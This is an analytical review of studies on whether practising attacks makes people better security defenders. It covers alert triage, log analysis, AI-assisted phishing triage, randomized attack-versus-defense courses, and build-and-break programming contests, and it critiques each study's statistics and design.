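| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 100% | 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |

Flagging fewer harmless events greatly improves a detector's precision, while catching every attack hardly improves it. The same detector would look excellent if one in ten events on the network were an attack.

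These numbers are close to real ones. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019) describes the monitoring system at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, where Roden worked as an analyst. Each day the system flagged about 10,000 "notable behaviors" and raised about 100 alarms, but only two to four of these events were actual incidents. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that analysts at larger organizations process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed compromises.

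Attack training could do more harm in judging network alerts than in code review if it makes people more suspicious but no better at telling real threats from false alarms.

### Knowing about attacks and knowing the network

Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015), in *Effects of Cyber Security Knowledge on Attack Detection*, built a simplified intrusion detection system (IDS) and compared people with and without security knowledge. As Roden describes the design, there were five scenarios. In four, an attacker defaced a website, planted a program that secretly records network traffic (a sniffer), overloaded a service until it stopped working (denial of service), or stole confidential data. The other contained no attack. Each scenario consisted of 20 network events that appeared ten seconds apart. Participants judged which events were malicious and whether the whole sequence amounted to an attack.

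People with more security knowledge detected more of the malicious events and mislabeled fewer of the harmless ones. Greater willingness to report events as malicious cannot explain this, because it would have increased both detections and false alarms. Experts, unlike novices, could also tell different kinds of attack apart. But security knowledge helped less with deciding whether a whole sequence of events was an attack. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez concluded that accurate decisions also require knowledge of the particular network.

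For example, suppose a file transfer program starts on a web server at two in the morning and sends a large amount of data to another machine. A security expert knows that data thieves do this. Someone who works there may know that the nightly backup does it too, but that it normally goes to a different machine. The expert couldn't know the backup's usual destination from general expertise alone.

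The experiment supports this explanation only indirectly. It compared people with different levels of security knowledge, and the simulated network was new to all of them. If situated knowledge matters, they should have had difficulty with whole sequences, and they did, but a direct test would need a group that had already worked on the network.

Field research suggests the same. Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi (2009), in *Developing expertise for network intrusion detection*, interviewed analysts, examined their tools, read posts on a security mailing list and attended user group meetings. They found that the work requires a high degree of situated expertise as well as expertise in networking and security, and that much of the problem-solving depends too heavily on a changing environment to be specified in advance. Roden adds that analysts gain much of this knowledge by repeatedly adjusting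 the IDS to suit their organization, and that they find it hard to put into words. Interviews cannot show how much this knowledge improves accuracy, but the Chromium OS reviewers who caught more flaws in files they had often reviewed seem to have had the same kind of advantage.

A penetration tester who joins a new company starts without this knowledge. By attacking the company's network, the tester would learn some of it, such as which machines can reach which others, but probably not what the staff normally do.

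Roden describes the questionnaire that sorted participants as including theoretical and practical questions about networks and information security, and questions about experience with an IDS, but does not mention any about penetration testing or hacking contests. The experiment thus measured defensive and academic knowledge. Some of the experts may also have had experience attacking systems, but the comparison does not separate them from the rest.

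A companion experiment, *Training for the Unknown* (2015), is relevant to the argument that attackers learn quickly because they get fast feedback. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez trained 160 people to classify network events from one specific attack. After each trial, some saw exactly which events they had caught, missed or wrongly flagged, while others saw only numerical totals. Those with detailed feedback learned faster and became more accurate, so a defensive exercise can provide good feedback without anyone carrying out an attack. When the attack was new, however, the people who had seen only totals did better. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez suggest that familiar situations led people to search less deeply. Practice with a few known attacks, whether as attacker or defender, might have the same drawback.

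### A later study with different scenarios for each group

*Comparing the influence of cybersecurity knowledge on attack detection* (Saeed, 2024) reports a similar experiment in Sudan with 35 students and 40 security professionals, using Ben-Asher and Gonzalez's questionnaire. Experts detected about 55% of malicious events and wrongly flagged 15% of harmless ones, compared with 44% and 18% for novices.

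If the experts and novices judged the 109 alerts from the example above as accurately as they did in the study, the experts would pass on about 5 of the 9 real attacks and 15 false alarms, while the novices would pass on about 4 real attacks and 18 false alarms. The experts would do better but still miss nearly half the attacks.

Even this modest lead is hard to interpret, because novices judged ten scenarios and experts only three. Two equally skilled groups could each detect 60% of malicious events in easy scenarios and 30% in hard ones. A group given five easy and five hard scenarios would then average 45%, while a group given two easy and one hard would average 50%, and this would look like a difference in expertise.

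In Saeed's data, detection rates differed significantly between types of scenario. Experts clearly outperformed novices only when the attacker was stealing confidential data. Their lead in the sniffer scenario was borderline (p = 0.054), and there was no difference in the other scenarios. Saeed's summary describes the experts' scenarios as more complex, with long, patient intrusions and attacks on previously unknown flaws. If that is right, the comparison understates the experts' lead, but the results list the same four types of attack for both groups.

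The two groups are also harder to compare because the novices judged more scenarios, which gave them more chances to learn the task and more time to get tired of it. The novices worked in a university laboratory, while the experts worked online.

A more basic problem is that Saeed's event totals do not match the number of participants. With 20 events per scenario, 35 novices would have judged 7,000 events and 40 experts 2,400. Saeed reports 11,000 and 1,200, which would fit 55 novices and 20 experts. The completion times, 60 minutes for novices and 25 for experts, are also the same as those Roden gives for the 2015 experiment. Without an explanation for these figures, Saeed's study should not count as independent confirmation of the earlier one.

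It is also unclear whether Saeed's experts had experience carrying out attacks. Most had more than a year of experience in network operation and security, and 60% used an IDS at least monthly. All the experts could define a denial-of-service attack, compared with 36% of the novices, but this does not show that they had carried one out.

### Reading logs and investigating incidents

An alert is often only the start of the work. To find out what happened, an analyst may have to read the server's own records. If somebody tried the SQL injection from the online shop on a web server, it might leave a line like this invented one:

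```
203.0.113.7 [02:14:09] "GET /orders?name=x'%20OR%20'1'='1" 200 482113
```

The fields give the visitor's address, the time, the request, a code meaning that the server answered normally, and the size of the answer in bytes. Anybody who knows the trick will spot it in the request, but the size is more useful for judging whether it worked. If a normal answer is 2,000 bytes, an answer of 482,113 bytes looks like it contains everybody's orders. A person who has carried out such an attack would probably think to check the size, but would need to know the site to say what size is normal.

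Layman, Diffo and Zazworka (2014), in *Human Factors in Webserver Log File Analysis*, gave 65 IT professionals and novices excerpts from six web server logs. Accuracy and speed depended significantly on the type of attack, and high and low performers relied on different log fields. This suggests that part of the skill is knowing where to look, which an instructor could teach directly. But good analysts may choose better fields because they already understand the attack, in which case telling novices to look at the same fields would help less. The researchers grouped participants by performance and did not ask whether they had practiced attacks.

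McClain, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Human Performance within Computer Security Incident Response Teams*, studied longer investigations. They recorded 26 participants in Tracer FIRE, a training exercise run by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center. Over several days, teams of four to six examined digital evidence, solved puzzles for points and tried to identify who was behind a fictional series of attacks. Participants had rated their experience with six topics and eight software tools, from 0 (none) to 6 (more than three years).

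McClain and colleagues summarized these ratings in two ways: the sum of all 14 ratings and the highest single rating. Someone who has spent a few weeks on each topic and tool gets a total of 14 and a highest rating of 1. Someone with more than three years in two areas and none in the others gets a lower total, 12, but a highest rating of 6.

Total experience had virtually no correlation with points earned (−0.007), whereas the highest rating correlated fairly strongly (0.50). Depth in one area seems to have helped more than a little experience in many, which agrees with the code review studies in which specific experience helped. With only 26 people, however, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly −0.39 to 0.38 for total experience and 0.14 to 0.74 for the highest rating.

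The points are also a poor measure of individual skill. Teams solved puzzles together, but only the person who submitted the answer got the credit, and 14 of the 26 never submitted anything. People with deep experience in some area were more likely to submit answers. They may have solved more puzzles, or their teammates may have let them submit the team's answers.

Reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code, is the closest to an offensive skill on the experience survey, although defenders use it too. In a statistical model of participants' points, experience with reverse engineering ordinary compiled programs predicted fewer points, while experience with Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, strongly predicted more. The negative result deserves little weight because the model's three predictors were selected from 14 candidates using data from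 only 26 people, which often produces chance patterns.

### What false alarms do to an analyst

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested whether analysts judge alerts less well when most of them are false. The participants, mostly students, judged 50 "impossible travel" alarms, which an intrusion detection system raises when one account logs in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins. They decided whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst or dismiss it, and never learned whether they had been right.

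One real alarm showed logins from Seattle and Moscow within two hours, both through ordinary fixed internet providers. A false alarm, in which nobody had stolen the account, showed logins from Miami and London within an hour. The Miami login came through a mobile network, and a traveler's phone may still connect through its home country. Participants could look this up in a "Security Playbook", which also listed typical travel times and cities linked to earlier trouble. The playbook gave them some of the situated knowledge that analysts normally build up on the job. Still, Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, found that four of the mobile phone alarms were especially hard for one group, and suspected that people had missed or forgotten the relevant line.

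| | 25 true and 25 false alarms | 7 true and 43 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 25 | 26 |
| Median recall | 83% | 86% |
| Mean recall | 78% | 69% |
| Median precision | 80% | 33% |
| Mean share of correct decisions | 75% | 76% |
| Median time | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Layman and Roden found no significant difference in recall between the groups, but the group with more false alarms had much lower precision and worked more slowly. They inferred that an IDS with only 50% false alarms would make analysts substantially more accurate.

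However, the difference in base rates explains most of the fall in precision. The averages imply that the group with 25 false alarms escalated about 28% of them. If the same people had escalated true and false alarms at the same rates in the other condition, they would have escalated about 5.5 true alarms and 12 false ones, for a precision of 31%, close to the other group's 33%. The group with more false alarms escalated only about 23% of them, so its members were, if anything, slightly better at recognizing them. Reducing false alarms would save an organization a lot of work, but this experiment does not show that it improves anyone's judgment.

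The difference in time is harder to dismiss, but the groups were not comparable. The 2023 paper describes the assignment as random, but Roden's thesis on the same experiment says that a class of 20 students from an information security course were all put in the 50% group by mistake. They made up most of that group. People who volunteered outside class took longer over the task, and most of them were in the other group. Their greater patience could account for much of the 40% difference.

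The results on recall also depended on which alarms the researchers considered real. In the thesis, the group with more false alarms had two true alarms and a mean recall of 98%, against 84% for the group with 50% false alarms. By 2023, the group with more false alarms had seven true alarms, and its mean recall had fallen below the other group's. The counts for all 73 alarms imply that the researchers had reclassified five from false to true. If the people who wrote the alarms could change their minds about which ones deserved attention, some of the novices' "mistakes" may have been reasonable judgments.

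In the thesis's one result on expertise, Roden reports that participants with security experience had much higher precision, and takes this as support for Ben-Asher and Gonzalez. But only two participants had security experience, and both were in the 50% group. Their average precision was 77%, hardly above that group's average of 75%.

Other experiments give better evidence that rare attacks are harder to catch. Roden recounts that Sawyer and Hancock had 30 people judge 300 emails each, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. People detected a smaller share of the attacks when attacks were rarer. Layman and Roden summarize an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which participants practiced on alarms of which either 52% or 12% were real threats, and then all judged a set in which 32% were. Those who had seen more threats in practice caught more threats in the final set and raised fewer false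 alarms.

If offensive training is useful, part of the reason may therefore be that it exposes trainees to many real attacks. A defensive instructor could provide the same exposure with recorded attacks.

### Analysts who work with AI

AI systems now do some of this sorting. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent that helps analysts judge emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent, but because analysts were randomly assigned, the study gives stronger evidence about the effect of help than the comparisons of experts and novices do.

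Better judgment accounts for only part of the gain in speed. The agent also put the emails in order of priority, which Bono found was a significant source of efficiency. Suppose 10 of 100 reported emails are malicious and an analyst has time to read 10. In random order, the analyst will find one on average. If the agent puts all the malicious ones first, the base rate among the emails the analyst reads rises from 10% to 100%, and the same analyst with the same skill will find ten.

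Bono also found that analysts did not simply approve the agent's verdicts that an email was malicious. Whether they check verdicts that an email is harmless matters at least as much, because accepting a wrong one lets an attack through.

Analysts also turn to general-purpose models for knowledge they lack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, describes a field study in which 45 analysts at one organization sent GPT-4 3,090 queries over ten months. The most common topic was understanding commands, at 31%. An analyst who can ask what an unfamiliar command does may need less attack knowledge, but still has to know whether a colleague had a reason to run it. The study recorded what analysts asked, so it does not show whether they caught more attacks.

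Few other recent experiments involve working analysts. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) had 24 people work with language models on intrusion detection, but none was a professional analyst or had done the task before. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners, but leaves it for future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval.

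*How It's Made* (2026) tests participants' knowledge of offensive security, network protocols and intrusion detection with a questionnaire. In the experiment, students and three experienced analysts wrote rules for Suricata, a widely used IDS. Three experts are too few to show how much experience helps. The offensive questions cover only the tactics in the experiment's scenarios, and someone who had never attacked a system could answer them all correctly from a textbook.

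## Students randomly assigned to an attack course or a defense course

Mink's German dissertation, *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (2009), describes an experiment at RWTH Aachen University in March 2007 that randomly assigned students to practice attacking or defending. None of the experiments described so far did this. Mink had taught attack techniques since 2003, liked the results, and expected the students who practiced attacks to do better.

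### Two courses with the same lectures

More than 100 people applied for at most 48 places. Mink chose students aged 30 or under, most of them computer science students from Aachen. Each applicant had taken a 41-point multiple-choice test of security knowledge, and Mink counted those who scored 20 or more as having high prior knowledge. Mink randomly assigned students within the high and low groups to the two courses, so each course got a similar mix of beginners and advanced students. The participants did not know that they were in a study or that there were two kinds of course.

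Both courses lasted three days. The lectures were identical, and only some of the exercises that followed them differed:

| Topic | Offensive exercises | Defensive exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Unix systems | Crack passwords with extra word lists; remove the traces of a break-in | Write password rules; search for the traces of a break-in |
| Software | Exploit buffer overflows and timing errors | Find and fix errors in C programs |
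| Networks | Intercept passwords; impersonate another machine | Detect sniffers; set up encrypted connections and email |
| Malicious software | Install a rootkit and a Trojan horse | Search for rootkits; check whether anyone has altered system files |

A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a Trojan horse is a hostile program disguised as a useful one.

The two courses overlapped heavily. Mink could not devise a good offensive exercise on firewalls or a good defensive one on web applications, so both groups did the same work on those topics. For web applications, both practiced attacks on WebGoat, a deliberately insecure training site. The defensive group also cracked passwords, flooded their own machines with connection requests and installed a rootkit. The exercises differed in only five of the eight teaching modules, and even those five were partly shared.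 Each module had about an hour of exercises, so the two groups' training differed by less than five hours. The study therefore compared students who had more attack practice with students who had less.

### Securing a neglected computer

On the last afternoon, each participant played an administrator newly responsible for a company's Linux computer. A sheet listed the permitted network services, the password rules and the intended firewall settings. Mink had planted twelve problems on the machine for participants to find and fix. They also had three configuration tasks, such as correcting the firewall. Each of the 15 items was worth one point, with half a point for a partial solution.

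The planted problems included a rootkit, an extra account with full administrator rights, several weak passwords and a running sniffer. Two forbidden services were also running, including finger, which Farmer and Venema had warned about in 1993. Another problem was a decoy, a harmless file whose name made a detection program report a well-known rootkit. Participants got credit for opening the file and recognizing the false alarm. The rest of the exam measured recall and the ability to make repairs, but not precision.

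| Average score out of 15 | Offensive course | Defensive course |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 6.11 | 5.70 |
| High prior knowledge | 6.82 | 5.96 |
| Low prior knowledge | 5.41 | 5.45 |

The offensive group led by 0.41 points, less than half of one planted problem. If the two courses were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time (p = 0.529).

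Advanced students in the attack course outscored those in the defense course by 0.86 points, while beginners in the two courses scored almost the same. A difference this large between advanced students and beginners would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.489), and each of the four subgroups had only about 11 people. The result is therefore weak evidence for the possibility, raised by Mink, that attack practice helps only people who already know the basics.

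Prior knowledge did not have a significant effect either. Students in the high group had scored about twice as many points on the entry test as those in the low group, but they scored only 0.96 points higher on the exam (p = 0.145). With so few participants, the exam could not clearly separate advanced students from beginners, so it was unlikely to detect the effect of a few hours of different exercises.

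### How many students it would take

Mink concluded that the study needed more data, and the published figures can be used to estimate how much more. They imply that the study had 22 participants from the offensive course and 21 from the defensive course. For example, 36.4% of the offensive group and 14.29% of the defensive group considered their own computers insecure, which fits 8 of 22 and 3 of 21.

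The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores ran from 5.2 to 7.0 in the offensive course and from 4.7 to 6.75 in the defensive course. An interval of this kind extends about 2.1 standard errors to each side of the average, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size. Working backward gives the spread of individual scores:

```
offensive course:  0.90  / 2.08 = 0.433     0.433 × √22 = 2.03
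defensive course:  1.025 / 2.09 = 0.491     0.491 × √21 = 2.25
```

The combined standard deviation is about 2.14 points, so the lead of 0.41 points is an effect of about 0.19 standard deviations. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

```
15.7 / (effect size)² = 15.7 / 0.19² ≈ 430
```

Mink's study had 43 people, about a twentieth of that. If the true effect were 0.19 standard deviations, a study of this size would produce a significant difference less than one time in ten.

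The data are compatible with a true effect anywhere from a lead of about 0.9 points for the defensive course to a lead of about 1.7 points for the offensive course. A 1.7-point lead would matter a lot to an employer, because it would put the offensive group's score 30% above the defensive group's. The experiment makes a very large advantage for attack training of this length unlikely, but it does not show that the courses were equally good.

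A future study could need fewer than 860 students. A university might decide that a lead of half a planted problem is too small to justify rewriting a course, and look only for a lead of at least one full point. About 73 students per group would be enough to detect a lead of that size.

### What the offensive group learned

The offensive group improved more on the multiple-choice knowledge test, which participants took again at the end. Its average rose from 19.6 to 28.2 points, while the defensive group's rose from 19.9 to 25.5. Mink did not test this difference for significance. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, allowing for prior knowledge, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the gap in final scores. This is better evidence of an effect than anything in the exam results, although the test score is one of several outcomes Mink measured.

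The extra knowledge did not clearly help participants secure a machine. Beginners in the offensive course gained 12.8 points on the knowledge test, compared with 9.1 for beginners in the defensive course, but they did no better on the exam. Some of the knowledge test questions may also have suited the offensive group. One of the hardest was which program a person could use to launch a denial-of-service attack from many machines at once.

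Mink also reports that the offensive course raised security awareness 45.7% more than the defensive course did. That figure comes from small average gains, about 2.5 and 1.8 points on a 36-point scale, and the offensive group still finished slightly below the defensive group. The gains also compare answers to different questions, since people were asked before the course what they did and after it what they intended to do.

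### What each group looked for

The exam records also contain some evidence that the two groups searched differently. Participants from the offensive course tended to look for rootkits first, and they found the sniffer earlier and more often. Those from the defensive course got to weak passwords and open network ports sooner. This is surprising because the defensive exercises had included searching for rootkits and detecting sniffers, while the offensive exercises had covered password cracking in more depth. Mink suggests that people who have practiced attacks have a better sense of which threats are serious. For example, someone who has installed a rootkit and seen it hide files might well check for one before reviewing the password rules.

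However, Mink's method mixed the order in which people found problems with whether they found them at all. A problem got 1 point for each person who found it first, 2 for each who found it second, and so on, plus 16 for each person who never found it. Problems with low totals were treated as found early. Suppose 10 of 20 people find the sniffer first and the other 10 never find it. The total is 10 × 1 + 10 × 16 = 170, the same as if all 20 had found it about halfway through their work. Mink did not test whether chance could explain the differences in order.

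Mink reconstructed each search from participants' notes, the files they had changed and logs of their typing, but these records were also incomplete because some participants had deleted their command history. The offensive exercises had taught people to remove such traces, although Mink does not say which course these participants had taken.

Even if the difference in search order is real, which order is better depends on the state of the machine. Checking for rootkits first makes sense if an intruder may already have entered, but on a clean machine it is better to close open ports and replace weak passwords first.

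### How the flaws could have affected the result

Several problems with the experiment favored the offensive course. The defensive course took place a week earlier, and its participants suffered system crashes and full disks. Lectures started late, exercises were cut short, and the instructors sometimes had no time to go over the solutions. By the following week, the instructors knew how to prevent the worst of these problems and had become better at lecturing.

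The instructors also knew the hypothesis, because they were the experimenters. Each of the three taught the same modules in both courses, which Mink argues very probably rules out bias from their expectations. This arrangement prevents one course from getting the better teachers, but not bias if all three expected the offensive course to work better and taught it with more enthusiasm.

However, the exam may have favored the defensive course. Students in that course had practiced searching for rootkits, detecting sniffers, checking for altered files and setting up encrypted remote access, all of which came up on the exam. The overlap between the courses would have tended to shrink any real difference, whichever course was better. It is hard to say what the result would have been without these problems.

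There was only one class of each kind, so anything that happened to one class, such as a week of crashes, looks like an effect of the teaching method. Adding more students to the same two classes would not have solved this problem. A larger study would need many classes, which raises the number of students required. If 5% of the variation in scores comes from which class a student attended, and each class has 20 students, detecting the effect that Mink observed would take about 840 students for each type of course instead of 430. That means 42 offensive and 42 defensive classes.

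The length of the training also limits what the result says about experienced attackers. Three days cannot turn a student into a penetration tester.

### The second attempt in 2008

Mink repeated the study in early 2008 with two courses in Mannheim and two in Aachen. This time the two groups' exercises differed more. For example, only the offensive group used password crackers, while the defensive group spent more time on password rules. Participants took the first knowledge test at the start of the course instead of at home, where they could have looked up the answers. They also answered a third questionnaire some weeks after the course, to measure how much they had retained. Mink offered chocolate and a chance to win a USB stick, and nearly everyone replied. In Mannheim the researchers recorded participants' screens during the exam. The recordings showed much more clearly how participants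 searched, but took a long time to analyze.

Because of these changes, Mink could not combine the new data with the 2007 data, and left the new results for a separate publication. In their 2010 paper, Mink and Greifeneder report "a tendency in favor of the offensive approach". This wording is weak evidence of an effect, because Mink's dissertation also describes the 2007 results, which had a p-value of 0.529, as a tendency. After the second run, Mink still thought that the offensive and defensive material needed better separation.

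### Learning about attackers without attacking

If the offensive students' search order came from knowing what intruders do, an instructor might be able to teach that knowledge without attack practice. *Enhanced Training for Cyber Situational Awareness* (Stevens-Adams, Carbajal and colleagues, 2013) tested this kind of teaching on 13 employees of Sandia National Laboratories. Seven spent three days learning the functions of security analysis tools, much as a software vendor would teach them. The other six spent those days in what the researchers called narrative-based training, which covered attackers' tactics, how the tools apply to them, and the role of someone responding to an attack. Both groups then trained on the tools together for two more days.

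The participants next formed three teams for Sandia's Tracer FIRE exercise. One team had only tool training, one had only narrative training, and one was mixed. The narrative team scored 11,182 points, the tool team 10,480 and the mixed team 9,811, but these differences were not significant. The project's longer report, *Enhanced Training for Cyber Situational Awareness in Red versus Blue Team Exercises* (Carbajal, Stevens-Adams and colleagues, 2012), reports that the tool team led at first but the narrative team did best as the challenges got harder.

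A larger difference appeared when the teams had 30 minutes to draw a diagram of the whole attack. In the true story, the attackers' activities formed five plot lines that connected at 13 points.

| Team | Plot lines recognized | Meeting points recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative training | 5 of 5 | 7 of 13 |
| Mixed | 4 of 5 | 0 of 13 |
| Tool training | 3 of 5 | 0 of 13 |

All three teams had found about the same number of clues, so the narrative team seems to have been better at connecting them. This is an important part of an analyst's work, because an analyst who treats a stolen password, a strange login and a large file transfer as three separate incidents may deal with each one and still miss the intruder behind them.

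But this comparison includes only three teams, and teams can differ for many reasons. If the training made no difference, the teams would still have a one-in-six chance of finishing in the predicted order, with the mixed team in the middle. Carbajal and colleagues recorded who spoke to whom and found that the narrative team shared conversation more evenly, while one person seemed to dominate the tool team. Good communication could explain why the narrative team combined its clues better.

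The narrative team also started with more offensive experience. Its members reported an average of 2.5 years of hacking and three hacking contests, compared with 1.25 years and 1.25 contests in the tool team. The researchers had balanced the teams on skills questionnaire results, education and years of computer experience, but not on hacking experience. The extra experience could have helped the narrative team recognize how the attackers' steps fitted together. But it does not explain the whole ranking, because the mixed team reported almost no hacking and still drew a better diagram than the tool team.

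Later summaries dropped these cautions. A document from Sandia National Laboratories (2016) lists among its findings that training in adversary-based techniques "led to greater situational awareness". The original result is better read as a reason to repeat the experiment with more teams. If the result held up, it would support teaching defenders how attackers work, but it would not show whether they need to practice attacks themselves.

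### Training that measured knowledge or motivation

More recent studies of hands-on training have mostly measured outcomes other than defensive performance. *Cyber Security Training 2.0*, by Huber, Kohlegger and colleagues, randomly assigned 28 people to learn about SQL injection from theory alone or from the same theory plus practical exercises. Everyone answered the same five multiple-choice questions before and after. The group with exercises gained significantly more overall, but not on the one question that asked them to apply what they had learned to an unfamiliar situation (p = 0.286). That question came closest to testing whether the skill carries over to new problems, but a single multiple-choice question was unlikely to detect a difference between groups this small.

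The reported scores also contain an error or an omission. Each question was worth one point, yet the group with exercises reportedly gained an average of 5.86 points on a five-point test. The original experiment also covered cross-site scripting, which the paper is meant to leave out, so the totals may include those questions by mistake.

Even with correct scores, the experiment would not show that attacking teaches more than defending. The exercise group got everything the theory group got plus extra practice. People who spent the same time repairing vulnerable queries might have improved as much. Huber and colleagues also did not ask anyone to find a flaw in a real program.

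*Incorporating Hacking Projects in Computer and Information Security Education* (Alashwali, 2014) used a survey to evaluate hacking projects in an undergraduate course in Saudi Arabia. The survey has the same weakness as the ratings in *CyberSecurity Challenges*.

Attack training for office workers may aim to change their habits. In *Security Awareness Training Through Experiencing the Adversarial Mindset*, Dalgaard, Janssen and colleagues built a platform where people without an IT background break into a fictional company. Participants use real attack tools, and a guide leads them through each step. They first enter a forgotten server through a flaw that an update would have fixed, and find old passwords. These no longer work, but one employee's password follows a pattern, so participants can guess the current one and read the company's shared files.

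Dalgaard and colleagues evaluated the platform with 34 participants and report promising results for participants' motivation to follow security policies. They did not measure whether participants could recognize an attack. Motivation also does not guarantee better habits. Before Mink's course, 85% of participants said that protecting their own computers was important or very important, but only about 30% encrypted their data or email, installed security updates regularly or backed up important files.

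## Students and contest teams who both built and attacked software

Mink gave two groups different exercises and then the same exam. Other instructors and contest organizers have had everyone both build and attack software, which lets researchers check whether the best attackers also build the most secure programs. These studies are larger than Mink's, but without random assignment they can show only which abilities are correlated.

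### One assignment in two halves

In *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos analyzed the work of 75 students in an introductory security course at New York University in autumn 2013. The students had a week to write a "defense monitor", a small Python program that stands between a user and a file and enforces separate permissions to read the file, overwrite its contents, and add text at the end. In one tricky case, a user may overwrite but not add text, and tries to write 100 characters to a 60-character file. The monitor should write the first 60 and discard the rest.

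Only after handing in their monitors did the students get the other half of the assignment. They received copies of everyone's monitors and had another week to write programs that got past as many of them as possible. Of the 75 monitors, 61 worked, and 68 students produced at least one valid attack. The researchers ran all 325 attack files against all 61 monitors, which made 19,825 trials, and gave each student two scores:

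```
attack score  = monitors that at least one of the student's files broke / 61
defense score = students who failed to break the student's monitor / 68
```

A student would have an attack score of 75% if their files together broke 46 monitors, and a defense score of 75% if 17 of the 68 attackers broke their monitor. Attack scores ranged from 23% to 92%.

One common flaw made many monitors easy to break. Some students stored the permissions once for the whole program instead of separately for each file, roughly like this:

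```
permissions = {}

def set_read(file, allowed):
    permissions["read"] = allowed
```

If the program forbids reading the payroll file and then allows reading the lunch menu, the later command overwrites the earlier one, and anybody can read the payroll. An attack that opened two files at once therefore worked against many monitors. The deliberately inadequate template that students started from seems to have had the same flaw, so some of them may have kept it.

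### Why the result looks one-sided

Hooshangi and colleagues concluded that students who wrote good monitors also wrote good attacks, but that writing good attacks did not correlate with writing good monitors. This cannot be literally true, because a correlation is the same in both directions. The paper gives no correlation coefficient for the defense and attack scores, and the claim must instead describe the shape of their scatter plot, in which each point is a student. Apparently, few students with a good monitor wrote poor attacks, while a fair number with good attacks wrote a poor monitor.

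An invented class of 60 students has this shape:

| | Good attackers | Poor attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good defenders | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Poor defenders | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 60 |

In this table, 90% of the good defenders are good attackers, but only 45% of the good attackers are good defenders. These percentages differ only because good attackers are twice as common as good defenders. The correlation is 0.35 in either direction. Attack ability still helps predict defensive ability, since only 10% of the poor attackers are good defenders.

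The scoring method could easily have made good attackers more common in the real class too. Both scores come from the same grid of students and monitors, and each successful attack raises the attacker's score and lowers the defender's, so the class's average attack and defense scores must add up to 100%. If the average student broke 65% of the monitors, the average monitor stopped only 35% of the students, and the class would look as if it had many good attackers who could not defend.

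Students could also score well with a single idea more easily in attack than in defense. Most students earned nearly all of their attack score from one script, and opening two files at once broke many monitors. A defender had to avoid that flaw and all the other common ones.

The order of the tasks probably mattered as well. Students wrote their monitors without seeing anyone else's, but by the time they attacked, they had spent a week on the problem and could read dozens of other solutions. A student who had not thought about multiple files might notice a classmate's code for handling them, realize why it was there, and then break every monitor that lacked it. This student would count as a good attacker and a poor defender, even if they could by then have written a much better monitor.

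These explanations account for the good attackers who wrote poor monitors. General programming ability could explain why the good defenders attacked well. Students who stored permissions correctly also avoided simple mistakes elsewhere in their monitors, which suggests that they were better programmers. Effort may also have contributed. Students who submitted more attack files tended to have higher attack scores (a correlation of 0.63), and hardworking students may have put more time into their monitors too.

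Students who broke their own monitors had mostly written poor ones, and their attacks were also the weakest. The poor monitors are unsurprising because almost any attack, including the author's own, will break a monitor with many flaws.

Hooshangi and colleagues suggest that students may benefit more from teaching that emphasizes defense, but acknowledge that they have not shown causation. A better test would randomly assign some students to attack an instructor's monitors before writing their own. If practice in attacking helps, those students should write better monitors than the others.

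### Contests for builders and breakers

Most security contests reward only breaking into systems or patching them. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) describes three contests from 2015 and 2016 that also rewarded writing a secure program. In all, 156 teams took part. Most of the contestants had just finished a series of online courses covering secure software and cryptography, and they had programmed for more than nine years on average.

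Each contest had three phases of about two weeks each. Teams first wrote a program to a given specification: a tamper-proof log for an art gallery, a bank with a cash machine, or a database whose users could share data selectively. Programs that passed all the required correctness tests qualified for the second phase, in which teams read one another's source code and submitted test cases that exposed bugs. The organizers' software checked most of these cases. A security bug earned four times as many points as an ordinary one. In the last phase, the builders could repair their programs.

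In the bank contest, for example, an attacker could listen in on the connection between the cash machine and the bank. Several programs encrypted their messages but did not number them or otherwise mark them as used. An attacker could therefore record an encrypted deposit message and resend it without being able to read it, and the bank would credit the account twice.

Because the breakers had the source code, their work was much like security code review, except that they had to prove each bug with a working test. The number of security bugs a team found is therefore a reasonable measure of both defensive performance and attacking skill.

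Parker and colleagues used regression to estimate how many more security bugs a team found if it had a given characteristic. Their final model covered 141 attacking teams:

| Characteristic | Additional security bugs found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team had also built a qualifying program | 4.0 | 0.13 to 7.92 |
| Each additional team member | 1.2 | 0.35 to 2.04 |
| Bank contest instead of log contest | 3.7 | 0.30 to 7.18 |
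| Database contest instead of log contest | 9.6 | 5.84 to 13.39 |

Teams that had built a qualifying program found more bugs than teams that hadn't, a difference about as large as that associated with three more team members. But the confidence interval runs from almost zero to nearly eight bugs, and the result is barely significant (p = 0.045). The researchers also chose their model by fitting every possible combination of eight characteristics and keeping the one with the best balance of fit and simplicity, which tends to make the remaining results look somewhat more certain than they are. An earlier analysis of only the log and bank contests put the builders' lead at 5.4 bugs, so the estimate shrank when the database contest was added.

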